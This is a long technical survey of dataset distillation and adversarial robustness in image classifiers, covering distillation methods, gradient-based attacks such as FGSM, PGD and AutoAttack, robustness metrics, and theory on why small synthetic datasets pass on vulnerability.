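# Dataset distillation and adversarial robustness: how synthetic training data passes on vulnerability, and how robustness can be put into it

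## What dataset distillation and adversarial robustness are

Dataset distillation is a machine learning technique that replaces a large training set with a very small synthetic one, built so that a model trained on it performs nearly as well as a model trained on the original. An algorithm adjusts the pixels of the synthetic images until they work well as training material, so they need not resemble photographs. Researchers also call the technique dataset condensation, and they measure a distilled set's size in images per class (IPC). CIFAR-10, a standard dataset in this research, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck. A distilled set of 10 IPC for CIFAR-10 has 100 images, one for every 500 training images.

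Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep classifying correctly when somebody slightly alters its input to make it fail. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way mostly lack it. A change to a photograph that no viewer would notice is often enough to make a network classify a cat as a truck. Researchers study how compressing the training data affects the robustness of the resulting models. Since the synthetic images are designed anyway, researchers also study whether they could be designed to make models trained on them robust.

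Dataset distillation began with *Dataset Distillation* (2018) by Wang, Torralba and colleagues. They compressed the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into ten synthetic images, one per digit. A small network trained on those ten reached 94% accuracy on test images, compared with 99% when trained on all the data. This required knowing the network's starting weights in advance. For networks with unknown random starting weights, 100 synthetic images gave 80% accuracy. The name comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Dataset distillation shrinks the training data instead of the model.

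Distillation is useful mainly because it makes repeated training faster. Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, cite an exhaustive search over network designs on CIFAR-10 that took 100 years of computing time on specialised chips, although the best designs each train in minutes. Distillation itself takes computing time, so it saves time overall only when many training runs share one distilled set. Zhao and Bilen report that the best method before theirs needed 15 hours of GPU time to make 500 synthetic CIFAR-10 images, as much as training six networks on CIFAR-10 itself.

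The other reason to distill a dataset is to save memory. In continual learning, a model is trained on new classes one after another and forgets the old ones unless it keeps training on a small store of examples from them. *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) found that synthetic images worked better in such a store than selected real ones. *Enabling On-Device Learning via Experience Replay with Efficient Dataset Condensation* (2024) applies the same idea to devices with little memory and computing power, but cautions that most condensation methods assume labelled data and heavy offline computation.

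### The two-level objective and its substitutes

Write $D$ for the real training set, $S$ for the synthetic one and $\theta$ for the weights of a network. The loss $L(D,\theta)$ is a number that grows as the network with weights $\theta$ does worse on the data $D$. Dataset distillation then looks for

$$S^{*}=\arg\min_{S} L(D,\theta_S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_S=\arg\min_{\theta} L(S,\theta).$$

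The condition on the right is the inner level, which trains a network on the synthetic set. The expression on the left is the outer level, which measures that network's loss on the real data and adjusts the pixels of the synthetic images to lower it. Neither level includes adversarial examples, so nothing in the objective rewards robustness.

Wang and colleagues first solved the problem for an inner level of a single training step. One step of gradient descent from starting weights $\theta_0$, with learning rate $\eta$, gives

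$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta} L(S,\theta_0).$$

The new weights $\theta_1$ are a differentiable function of the synthetic pixels, so one can compute the loss on real data at $\theta_1$, differentiate it with respect to each pixel, and adjust the pixels to reduce it. Images optimized for a single set of starting weights $\theta_0$ looked like noise and worked badly from other starting weights, so the method averages the loss over many random ones.

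Realistic training takes hundreds of steps or more, and here the direct route becomes expensive. The gradient for the pixels has to pass back through the whole inner training run. Lei and Tao (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Dataset Distillation*, write out the chain rule for it, which contains the product

$$\frac{\partial \theta^{(T)}}{\partial \theta^{(k)}}=\prod_{i=k+1}^{T}\frac{\partial \theta^{(i)}}{\partial \theta^{(i-1)}},$$

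one matrix of derivatives for every training step between step $k$ and the last step $T$. The computer must keep the intermediate states in memory, and the calculation starts again each time the synthetic images change. Long products of matrices are also numerically delicate: as *Generalized Kernel Inducing Points by Duality Gap for Dataset Distillation* (2025) notes, the gradients that reach the outer level can explode or vanish.

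Most methods therefore replace the true objective with a proxy. They optimize the synthetic data to reproduce an intermediate signal that real data produces, such as a gradient or a set of internal features, and assume that this will lead to a good final model. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this assumption "fragile" in *Dataset Distillation by Influence Matching*, because a synthetic set can do very well on the proxy and still train a mediocre model. Their method instead estimates how the synthetic set would shift the final weights and matches that effect.

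A few methods still solve the original problem. *Embarassingly Simple Dataset Distillation* (2023) does so by sending the gradient back through only a randomly placed stretch of the training run. Lei and Tao describe another approach, which replaces the inner network with kernel ridge regression. This model's best fit has an exact formula, so there is no training run to send the gradient back through. Accuracy can drop when a real neural network trains on the resulting images.

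The proxy methods are grouped by what they match. In gradient matching, Zhao and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss on real images and on synthetic images of the same class, at the same weights, and adjust the synthetic pixels until the two gradients point the same way. They then train the network for some steps on the synthetic set and repeat the comparison at the new weights. They don't need to differentiate through the earlier steps.

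Distribution matching distils a dataset without training any networks. Zhao and Bilen pass real and synthetic images of one class through many randomly initialised networks and adjust the synthetic images until their average features match those of the real ones. This produced 500 synthetic CIFAR-10 images 45 times faster than the best gradient-matching method of the time.

Trajectory matching covers a longer stretch of training than a single gradient. In *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022) train networks on the full data and save their weights along the way as expert trajectories. They then optimize the synthetic images so that several training steps on them bring a network to nearly the same weights.

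A fourth family recovers images from a single trained network. Its first member, SRe2L, trains a network on the real data and then optimizes images until they reproduce the averages and variances that the network's normalisation layers recorded during training. According to *Fixed Anchors Are Not Enough* (2026), later variants start from patches of real images to stabilise the process.

Generative methods use a model that already produces images, either a generative adversarial network or a diffusion model. One method described in *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (Liu and Du, 2025) freezes the generator and optimizes its input vectors to make the images more useful for training, though not necessarily more realistic.

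The last two families have made it feasible to distill very large datasets. SRe2L handles ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in a thousand categories, at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels. The nested methods struggle to do this. On CIFAR-10, the matching methods remain the common reference. *TGDD* (Ran, Pu and colleagues, 2026) collects the accuracies below, all measured on unmodified test images. Its own method, also called TGDD, is a form of distribution matching that takes its features from networks at many stages of training.

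| Training data for CIFAR-10 | 1 IPC | 10 IPC | 50 IPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen real images | 14.4% | 26.0% | 43.4% |
| Gradient matching | 28.3% | 44.9% | 53.9% |
| Distribution matching | 26.0% | 48.9% | 63.0% |
| Trajectory matching | 46.3% | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| TGDD | 47.6% | 71.9% | 76.5% |

The full training set gives 84.8% with the same kind of small convolutional network, which is far below the best accuracy of larger networks on CIFAR-10. The comparison also slightly favors TGDD, because Ran and colleagues pack several lower-resolution images into each stored one. Models trained on distilled data can differ in accuracy by tens of percentage points even before they are attacked, which makes their robustness hard to compare.

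### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. For images, the usual limit is a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A change $\delta$ is within the budget if $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value in $\delta$. Digital images store 256 levels of brightness, which are 1/255 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, the common choice on CIFAR-10, lets every pixel value change by up to about 3% of its range.

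Any robustness result has to be read together with its attack budget. *DD-RobustBench* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of models trained on distilled data, uses a budget of 2/255 for its comparison on CIFAR-10, and accuracy under that attack is a poor guide to accuracy at 8/255.

The change is adversarial because somebody chooses it to exploit a particular model's weaknesses. Robustness to distribution shift is a different property, since fog or a new camera alters images in ways that don't depend on the model. Backdoor attacks also differ from adversarial examples because the attacker tampers with the training data to plant a trigger that causes errors later, while an adversarial example requires changing only the test input.

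The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. The attacker runs the image through the model and computes the loss for the correct label. Then the attacker computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels, leaving the weights alone, and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

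Here $L(\theta,x,y)$ is the loss on a single image $x$ with correct label $y$. A final step clips the pixels to the valid range from 0 to 1.

The sign of the gradient is used because it gives the largest rise in loss for a change of limited size. Over a small neighbourhood the loss is roughly linear, so a change $\delta$ raises it by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel value $i$. If each $\delta_i$ is between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the largest possible rise is $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, which is reached by setting $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, counting the three colours separately. Changing each one raises the loss very little, but the sum can be enough to change the model's answer.

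FGSM trusts the linear picture over the whole distance $\varepsilon$, which is often too far. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

1. Start from the original image, usually with random noise added inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current image.
3. Move each pixel by a small step $\alpha$, for instance 2/255, in the direction of the gradient's sign.
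4. Wherever a pixel has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, bring it back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Return to the second step, typically for ten to a hundred rounds.

The fourth step is the projection that gives the method its name. Attackers often repeat the procedure from several random starts and keep whichever result fools the model.

PGD requires its user to choose settings such as the step size and the number of rounds, and a poor choice makes a model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, by Croce and colleagues, removes most of these choices and combines four attacks. The first two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, and the second uses a different loss, which does not change when the model's outputs are scaled up or down. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's answer.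 The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, using only the model's outputs and no gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, so the accuracy it reports is never higher than the accuracy under any single attack.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a specified attack and budget are applied to those images. To measure robust accuracy for distilled data, Wu and colleagues distil the training set, train a fresh network on the result, attack the original test images rather than the distilled ones, and count how many the network still classifies correctly.

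A third measure, the drop rate, expresses the loss relative to where the model started:

$$\text{drop rate}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

A model with 53.99% clean accuracy and 3.72% robust accuracy loses 50.27 percentage points under attack. Dividing that loss by the clean accuracy gives a drop rate of 93%, which means that under attack the model gets wrong about 93 of every 100 inputs it had classified correctly.

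The drop rate allows comparison between models of unequal accuracy, but it can make weak models look better than they are. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 20% under attack and another's falls from 30% to 15%. The second has the lower drop rate, 50% against 75%, yet it classifies fewer images correctly both before and after the attack.

The extreme case is a model that gives the same answer to every image. On ten balanced classes, such as the CIFAR-10 test set, it is right 10% of the time. No attack can change its answer, so its robust accuracy is also 10% at any attack budget, and its drop rate is zero. A model must exceed this baseline for its robustness to be useful, but a real model can fall well below it, as the one with 3.72% does. A robust accuracy of 12% on CIFAR-10 is therefore only slightly better than giving a constant answer, whatever the drop rate. The baseline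 falls as the number of classes rises, to 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It is especially important to check the baseline with distilled data, because models trained on one image per class may be only a few points above it even before an attack.

Robust accuracy can also be too high because of gradient masking. FGSM and PGD rely on the model's gradients, so they can fail when those gradients are useless, even though adversarial examples remain all around the model's inputs. This happens, for example, when the model's outputs are so extreme that the loss is almost flat near the image, or when a random or non-differentiable operation comes between the input and the output. A well-known case is "defensive distillation", a defence that does not involve distilled datasets. It trains a second network on the softened class probabilities of a first, and mainly shrinks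 the gradients that an attacker would follow.

One sign of gradient masking is that a one-step attack such as FGSM lowers accuracy more than an iterative one such as PGD. PGD can reach any image that FGSM can, and it recomputes the gradient at each step, so it should lower accuracy at least as much. If it doesn't, the gradients have probably pointed it in the wrong direction.

The other common sign is a large gap between a model's accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack. Some gap is normal, since AutoAttack takes the worst outcome of four attacks. But if a model kept 40% accuracy under PGD and 5% under AutoAttack, PGD would have missed existing adversarial examples for most of the inputs in that 40%. Neither sign is proof, because PGD with too few rounds or a badly chosen step size can produce the same pattern, so a stronger attack is needed to settle the question.

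### Adversarial training and its cost

The standard way to make a model robust is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated afresh against the current model. Its objective is a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

For each image $x$ with label $y$, the inner maximization searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to lower the average loss $\mathbb{E}$ over these worst cases. For a deep network, the inner maximum can't be computed exactly, so in practice a few steps of PGD approximate it.

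Those rounds make adversarial training slow. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch of images. With seven rounds of PGD, each batch needs seven such pairs of passes to build the adversarial examples and an eighth to update the weights, so training takes about eight times as long. Reusing saved adversarial examples would not work, because each was built against weights that the next update changes. The model soon learns to resist the old examples but remains vulnerable to new ones.

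Robust dataset distillation aims to move this computation into the distillation stage, so that ordinary training on the distilled set produces a robust model and the user never has to run an attack. The full objective adds a third level to the two-level one, an attack on the model that the inner level has trained. Robustness is hard to achieve this way because adversarial training relies on examples that change along with the model, and a distilled set stays fixed throughout training.

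## How a synthetic dataset passes on vulnerability to adversarial examples

A network is vulnerable to adversarial examples because of the patterns it relies on. A distilled set contains only images and labels, so it can pass on the vulnerability only if training on it makes a new network rely on similarly fragile patterns. The argument that this happens is based partly on theorems about very simple models and experiments with datasets of ordinary size, and some of its steps have little direct evidence from distilled data.

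### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Li, Ma and colleagues observe in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) that most distillation methods do not control robustness. This alone does little to show that synthetic data passes on vulnerability, because optimizing for accuracy would not favour fragile patterns if they were useless for classification.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that fragile patterns are in fact very useful. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

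$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0.$$

It is robustly useful if some of that correlation survives the worst change an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0,$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes. A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. It predicts the label on clean images, but a small perturbation can reverse it. Ordinary training lowers the loss by using any feature that correlates with the label, and nothing in the loss separates the robust ones from the rest.

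If this account is right, a training set without non-robust features should produce a fairly robust network even under ordinary training, and one in which only non-robust features predict the label should still produce an accurate network. Ilyas and colleagues built both kinds of dataset from CIFAR-10.

### A dataset that carries robustness

To build what they call a "robustified" dataset, Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard deep network, and took the activations of its last hidden layer as the features it uses. Call the mapping from an image to those activations $g$. For each training image $x$ they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to solve

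$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2.$$

The result $x_r$ received the label of $x$. The starting image was unrelated to that label, so anything left over from it should be useless for prediction. The useful features in $x_r$ should mostly be those of the robust network.

They then trained a new network normally on these images and attacked it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the construction using features from a normally trained network. Their attacks limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the largest change to a pixel, so the budgets are not comparable with those given in units of 1/255. A length of 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 2.3/255, though an attacker can concentrate it on fewer pixels.

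| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, length 0.25 | Robust accuracy, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified images, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control images, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified images gives a network some real robustness, though far less than adversarial training does. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to overfitting and partly to how the robustified images differ from real ones. When they started the optimization from random noise instead of a photograph, robust accuracy against perturbations of length 0.5 rose to 29.40%. They also checked for gradient masking by running up to 2,500 rounds of PGD and adding an attack with a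 different loss. Neither check lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points.

The effect occurred even when the new network had a different architecture from the one that supplied the features, so the images carry something more general than a coded copy of one network's weights.

### A dataset that carries only fragile features

The other construction prevents robust features from contributing to correct predictions. Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a new target class and altered the image with 100 rounds of PGD, within a Euclidean budget of 0.5, so that an ordinarily trained network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the altered image with the target class. The whole dataset looks mislabelled to a person, who might, for example, see a photograph of a dog labelled "frog" without noticing that the image had been altered.

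They trained a new network on these pairs and tested it on unmodified test images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, it reached 63.3% accuracy when they had chosen the target classes at random, and 43.7% when they had moved every class to the next one in a fixed order. Guessing would give 10%, and the original training set gives 95.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed-order targets.

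The fixed-order result, 43.7%, is the stronger evidence. In that version, every training image that looks like a dog has the label "frog", so a network that relied on visible shapes would call test dogs frogs and score close to zero. The network must have used the patterns that PGD added. In the random version, the perturbation can also add faint robust features of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leakage accounts for a small amount of accuracy.

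Non-robust features need not be the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit such features, and a network cannot learn to classify real images from those examples. But the mislabelled dataset shows that non-robust features improve clean accuracy, so a distillation procedure that optimizes for clean accuracy can be expected to keep them.

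### From ordinary datasets to distilled ones

Neither dataset is distilled in the sense used here, because each contains 50,000 new images, one for every original. They show that training data can carry robustness or fragility, but not that 100 images can. Ilyas and colleagues also distinguish their work from dataset distillation. They describe the method of Wang and colleagues as encoding a trained model's weights in the images, whereas they wanted to control which features the images contain.

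The control images are made in the way most similar to distillation. They match the internal features of an ordinarily trained network, and a model trained on them has good clean accuracy and almost no robustness. Trajectory matching and SRe2L also derive their targets from networks ordinarily trained on real data, so one would expect a similar outcome. The comparison is weaker for distribution matching with randomly initialised networks, because there is no trained network whose learned features the images could copy. Fragile patterns can still enter the images, since random networks respond to them too, but the control experiment does not measure how many enter this way.

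If distillation is exact, training on the distilled set produces the same weights as training on the full data. The two models then give the same output on every input, so they are vulnerable to the same adversarial examples and have the same robust accuracy at every perturbation budget.

In some simple models, a small synthetic dataset can reproduce the solution learned from the full data. *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi, 2026) summarises the earlier theory. Izzo and Zou proved that, for linear ridge regression, as many synthetic points as there are input dimensions are enough to reproduce the full-data solution exactly. Chen and colleagues later reduced the number to one point per class, for linear ridge regression and some kernel methods. *On the Size and Approximation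 Error of Distilled Sets* (2023) proves that small distilled sets exist for kernel ridge regression and bounds the approximation error.

Perfect distillation thus preserves vulnerability without adding to it. If models trained on distilled data are more or less robust than models trained on the full data, the difference must come from what distillation fails to reproduce. Real distilled sets lose a good deal, as the lower clean accuracy of models trained on them shows, and there is no general reason to expect them to lose robust and non-robust features equally.

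Non-robust features also transfer easily between architectures. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-order mislabelled images, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that, after normal training, were most often fooled by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. Distilled data usually has to work for networks other than the one used to make it. If its images contain non-robust features that different architectures share, changing the architecture is unlikely to remove the vulnerability.

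### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why patterns that nobody can see are so useful to a network and to an attacker. It computes a score $w^\top x$, the sum of every pixel value multiplied by its weight, and chooses the class by the sign of the score. As with FGSM, the most damaging change moves every pixel value by the full budget, here against the sign of its weight:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w^\top(x+\delta)=w^\top x-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|.$$

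If each of the 3,072 weights for a CIFAR-10 image is 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 30.72. With a budget of 4/255, about 0.0157, the attack lowers the score by $0.0157\times 30.72\approx 0.48$. An image with a score of 0.4 drops to $-0.08$ and changes class, although no pixel has changed visibly. Changing a single pixel value by the same amount would move the score by less than 0.0002.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel value moves up or down by 4/255 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.009. Training with random noise therefore gave little protection to a network for handwritten digits in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The network still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, close to the 89.4% it misclassified when trained without noise. Training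 on FGSM examples reduced this to 17.9%.

Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies both the score and the change a perturbation can make to it by ten, so only their ratio matters. The smallest budget that brings a linear classifier to its decision boundary is $|w^\top x|/\sum_i|w_i|$, and any larger budget is enough to flip the answer. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a perturbation of twice this size, which turns the score into its exact negative. In the example above, the answer for the image with a score of 0.4 flips at a budget just above 3.3/255.

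The same arithmetic can produce a non-robust feature. Suppose that every pixel value is on average 0.005 above the midpoint between the classes for one class and 0.005 below it for the other, with independent random variation of standard deviation 0.1. One pixel value alone identifies the class 52% of the time. The classifier with all weights at 0.01 combines 3,072 pixel values and is right 99.7% of the time. An attack with budget 4/255 can move each value by about three times the 0.005 offset, which reverses the pattern and makes the classifier wrong on almost every image. More training data would not help, because the pattern is smaller than the perturbation.

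Goodfellow and colleagues observed this on real images with a linear model, a logistic regression that separates handwritten threes from sevens. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with a budget of 0.25. That budget is very large by CIFAR-10 standards, but the digits are nearly black and white, so people can still read them easily.

Their larger claim, that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, has held up less well. Many networks apply one linear formula within a small region of inputs and a different one in the next region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 analysis of those regions, found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that moving in the FGSM direction crosses more region boundaries than moving in a random one. Ilyas and colleagues add that less linear classifiers have not proved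 more robust. The linear sum is less reliable for a deep network when the gradient changes quickly around an image, and some robust distillation methods penalize that change.

This does not mean that deep networks must be vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a linear one, can represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still separates the classes. But ordinary training does not require the network to find such a function, whether it uses the original dataset or a distilled one.

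### Whether a small number of examples is itself the cause

Another explanation blames the size of the distilled set, since robust classification may need more examples than ordinary classification does. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a model with two classes. Each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

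$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^{*},\,\sigma^{2}I),\qquad \|\theta^{*}\|_2=\sqrt{d},\qquad \sigma\le c\,d^{1/4}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $\theta^{*}$ is the unknown centre of class $+1$, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $c$ is a constant. The classes are mirror images, and each coordinate of $\theta^{*}$ is about 1 in size.

In this model a single labelled example is enough for a linear classifier with at most 1% error on clean data, with high probability. The classifier just uses the example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. For robust error of at most 1%, averaging $n$ such examples works once $n\ge c_2\,\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt d$, for budgets between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. A matching lower bound covers every possible learning algorithm. For noise of order $d^{1/4}$ and a centre drawn at random, if

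$$n\le c_2'\,\frac{\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

the expected robust error is at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$, which is practically the error of a constant answer.

The linear example shows where the square root comes from. The average of $n$ examples equals $\theta^{*}$ plus noise of size about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$ in each coordinate. On a new image, the useful part of the score adds up to about $d$. The noise in the weights mostly cancels on clean images, but an attacker can shift every coordinate of the image so that the noise adds up instead, which lowers the score by up to about $\varepsilon\,d\cdot d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$. The useful part is larger only if $n$ exceeds roughly $\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt d$. Unlike the faint brightness pattern above, the true pattern here is strong enough to survive the attack. The classifier is fragile only because it has estimated that pattern badly.

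It is tempting to conclude that 100 synthetic images are too few for robustness. The theorem does not support that. It concerns examples drawn independently from the data distribution, and a distilled image is computed from the whole training set. In the Gaussian model one can write down a distilled set of a single point,

$$z=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i x_i,$$

with the label $+1$, where $N$ is the size of the original training set. The one-example rule turns $z$ into the average of all $N$ examples. If $N$ was large enough for robustness, this one synthetic point is enough too. The lower bound still applies to distillation followed by training, since together they are one learning algorithm, but it limits the number of original examples and not the number of synthetic ones.

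In the same model, any single real example gives at least 99% clean accuracy with high probability, but almost no robustness for large $d$ and a fixed budget. The point $z$ is far better under attack but has nearly the same clean accuracy. A distillation method that uses only clean accuracy therefore has little to guide it towards $z$, even though the compression itself causes no loss.

Experiments on images confirm that robust accuracy needs more data than clean accuracy when networks are adversarially trained. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers with more than 600,000 training images. On SVHN, as the training set grew, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, their network fitted the training images even under attack but reached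 only 47% robust accuracy on test images, with clean accuracy of about 87%. These results apply directly to adversarial training on a small random selection of real images. Users of distilled data, however, normally use ordinary training. A shortage of examples can hardly be the main cause of vulnerability in that case, because ordinary training on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images already leaves almost no robustness, as the first row of the table above shows.

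The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the data and the model. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second distribution, in which every input value is either $+1$ or $-1$, as in a nearly black-and-white image. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each value back to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any perturbation with a budget below 1, and then one example is enough. A similar rounding step greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

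Improving robustness may not require more labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into a part for accuracy and a part for the stability of predictions under perturbation. Measuring stability requires no labels, and extra unlabelled images improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, more data does not always help. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more data can lower the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models, and cites a proof that it can widen the gap between them and ordinary models.

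There is one way in which a small number of synthetic images could matter directly. Wang and colleagues analysed linear regression with one step of gradient descent on $M$ synthetic points. Let $\tilde X$ be the matrix of those points, $\tilde t$ their targets, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\theta_0$ the starting weights. The step gives

$$\theta_1=\Big(I-\tfrac{\eta}{M}\tilde X^{\top}\tilde X\Big)\theta_0+\tfrac{\eta}{M}\tilde X^{\top}\tilde t.$$

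The result is independent of the starting weights only if the bracket is zero, which requires at least as many synthetic points as inputs. With 100 images and 3,072 inputs, training cannot change the weights in at least 2,972 directions, no matter how long it runs. Random starting weights in those directions remain after training and add to the sum of absolute weights that an attacker exploits. Starting from zero, or shrinking the weights during training, would avoid this. Convolutional networks, the usual choice in this research, should be less affected in their early layers, because their filters read small patches and even 100 images contain many thousands of different patches. It is unclear how much of the effect remains in a deep network.

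Theory for non-linear networks has so far dealt with clean accuracy. Kinoshita and colleagues study two-layer networks on tasks where the answer depends on the input only through $r$ directions out of $d$. They prove that distilled data can encode those directions and train a network that generalises well, using memory that grows as $r^{2}d+L$ up to logarithmic factors, where $L$ is the width of the network. They suggest this helps explain why some datasets are harder to distil than others. Published estimates put the intrinsic dimension of MNIST at about 13, SVHN at 19 and CIFAR-10 at 26. With 500 distilled images, gradient matching reaches roughly 98% accuracy on MNIST, 82% on SVHN and 54% on CIFAR-10.

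A network that finds the right directions can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, because a direction can be spread thinly over all the pixels, like the brightness pattern above, and its absolute weights then add up to a large sum.

### Lost diversity, margins and coarse patterns

Compression may also misplace the boundaries between classes. Li and colleagues write that heavy compression can reduce data diversity and effective margins, which may hurt robustness. They offer this as motivation for their method, which aims to enlarge the robust margin, not as a measured result. The robust margin of an image is the smallest lead of the correct class over its closest rival under any allowed perturbation, so it is positive exactly when the image withstands every allowed attack. For the linear classifier above, it is $y\,w^\top x-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$.

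With ten images per class, a network can draw its boundaries in many ways, some of which pass close to real test images. The network may separate the synthetic images by a wide margin, but this guarantees little about test images far from them. Ilyas and colleagues discuss a similar, older idea from Tanay and Griffin, who attribute adversarial examples to overfitted boundaries that tilt towards the data. Overfitting cannot fully explain adversarial examples, however, because a new network can learn to classify real images from the perturbations in the mislabelled dataset. This would be impossible if the perturbations only exploited accidents of an overfitted boundary.

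On CIFAR-10, a model's clean error rate does not determine the size of its margins. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training raised clean error from 4.75% to 9.17%, but it also raised robust accuracy against perturbations of length 0.5 from 0% to 70.90%. The lower clean accuracy of models trained on distilled data therefore does not by itself show that their margins are smaller. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a closer link for a simple synthetic dataset in many dimensions. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, they showed that any classifier's error rate on that dataset limits the average distance from an input to the nearest error. Models trained on distilled data make more errors than models trained on the full data, so in that setting the guaranteed limit on their margins would be tighter.

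Direct measurements on distilled data would settle more than these arguments can, but they are hard to find. The closest is in *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* (2023), which defines robustness through the smallest perturbation that changes a model's prediction. According to Wu and colleagues, that study relied mainly on DeepFool, an attack that searches for such minimal perturbations. This distance depends on both how far the correct class's score leads the others and how sensitive the model is to its input, so it doesn't show which of the two compression has changed. A useful comparison would report both, along with the size of the input gradient, for distilled images and for the same number of real ones. Without the real images, the effect of distillation can't be separated from the effect of having few images.

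Evidence on the frequency content of distilled images is similarly indirect. High-frequency content is detail that changes sharply from one pixel to the next, and a small perturbation can easily contain it. *DIVER* (2026) attributes the poor performance of distilled sets on unfamiliar architectures partly to high-frequency "noise" that suits only the architecture used to make them. It proposes passing the images through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it with some loss of detail. Reconstruction made the images worse for training the original architecture but better for training others. This fits the idea that the lost detail consisted of fragile, network-specific patterns. But high-frequency patterns are not necessarily non-robust, and the comparison measured only clean accuracy. A simple test would be to train models on the distilled images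 and on their reconstructions, then attack both.

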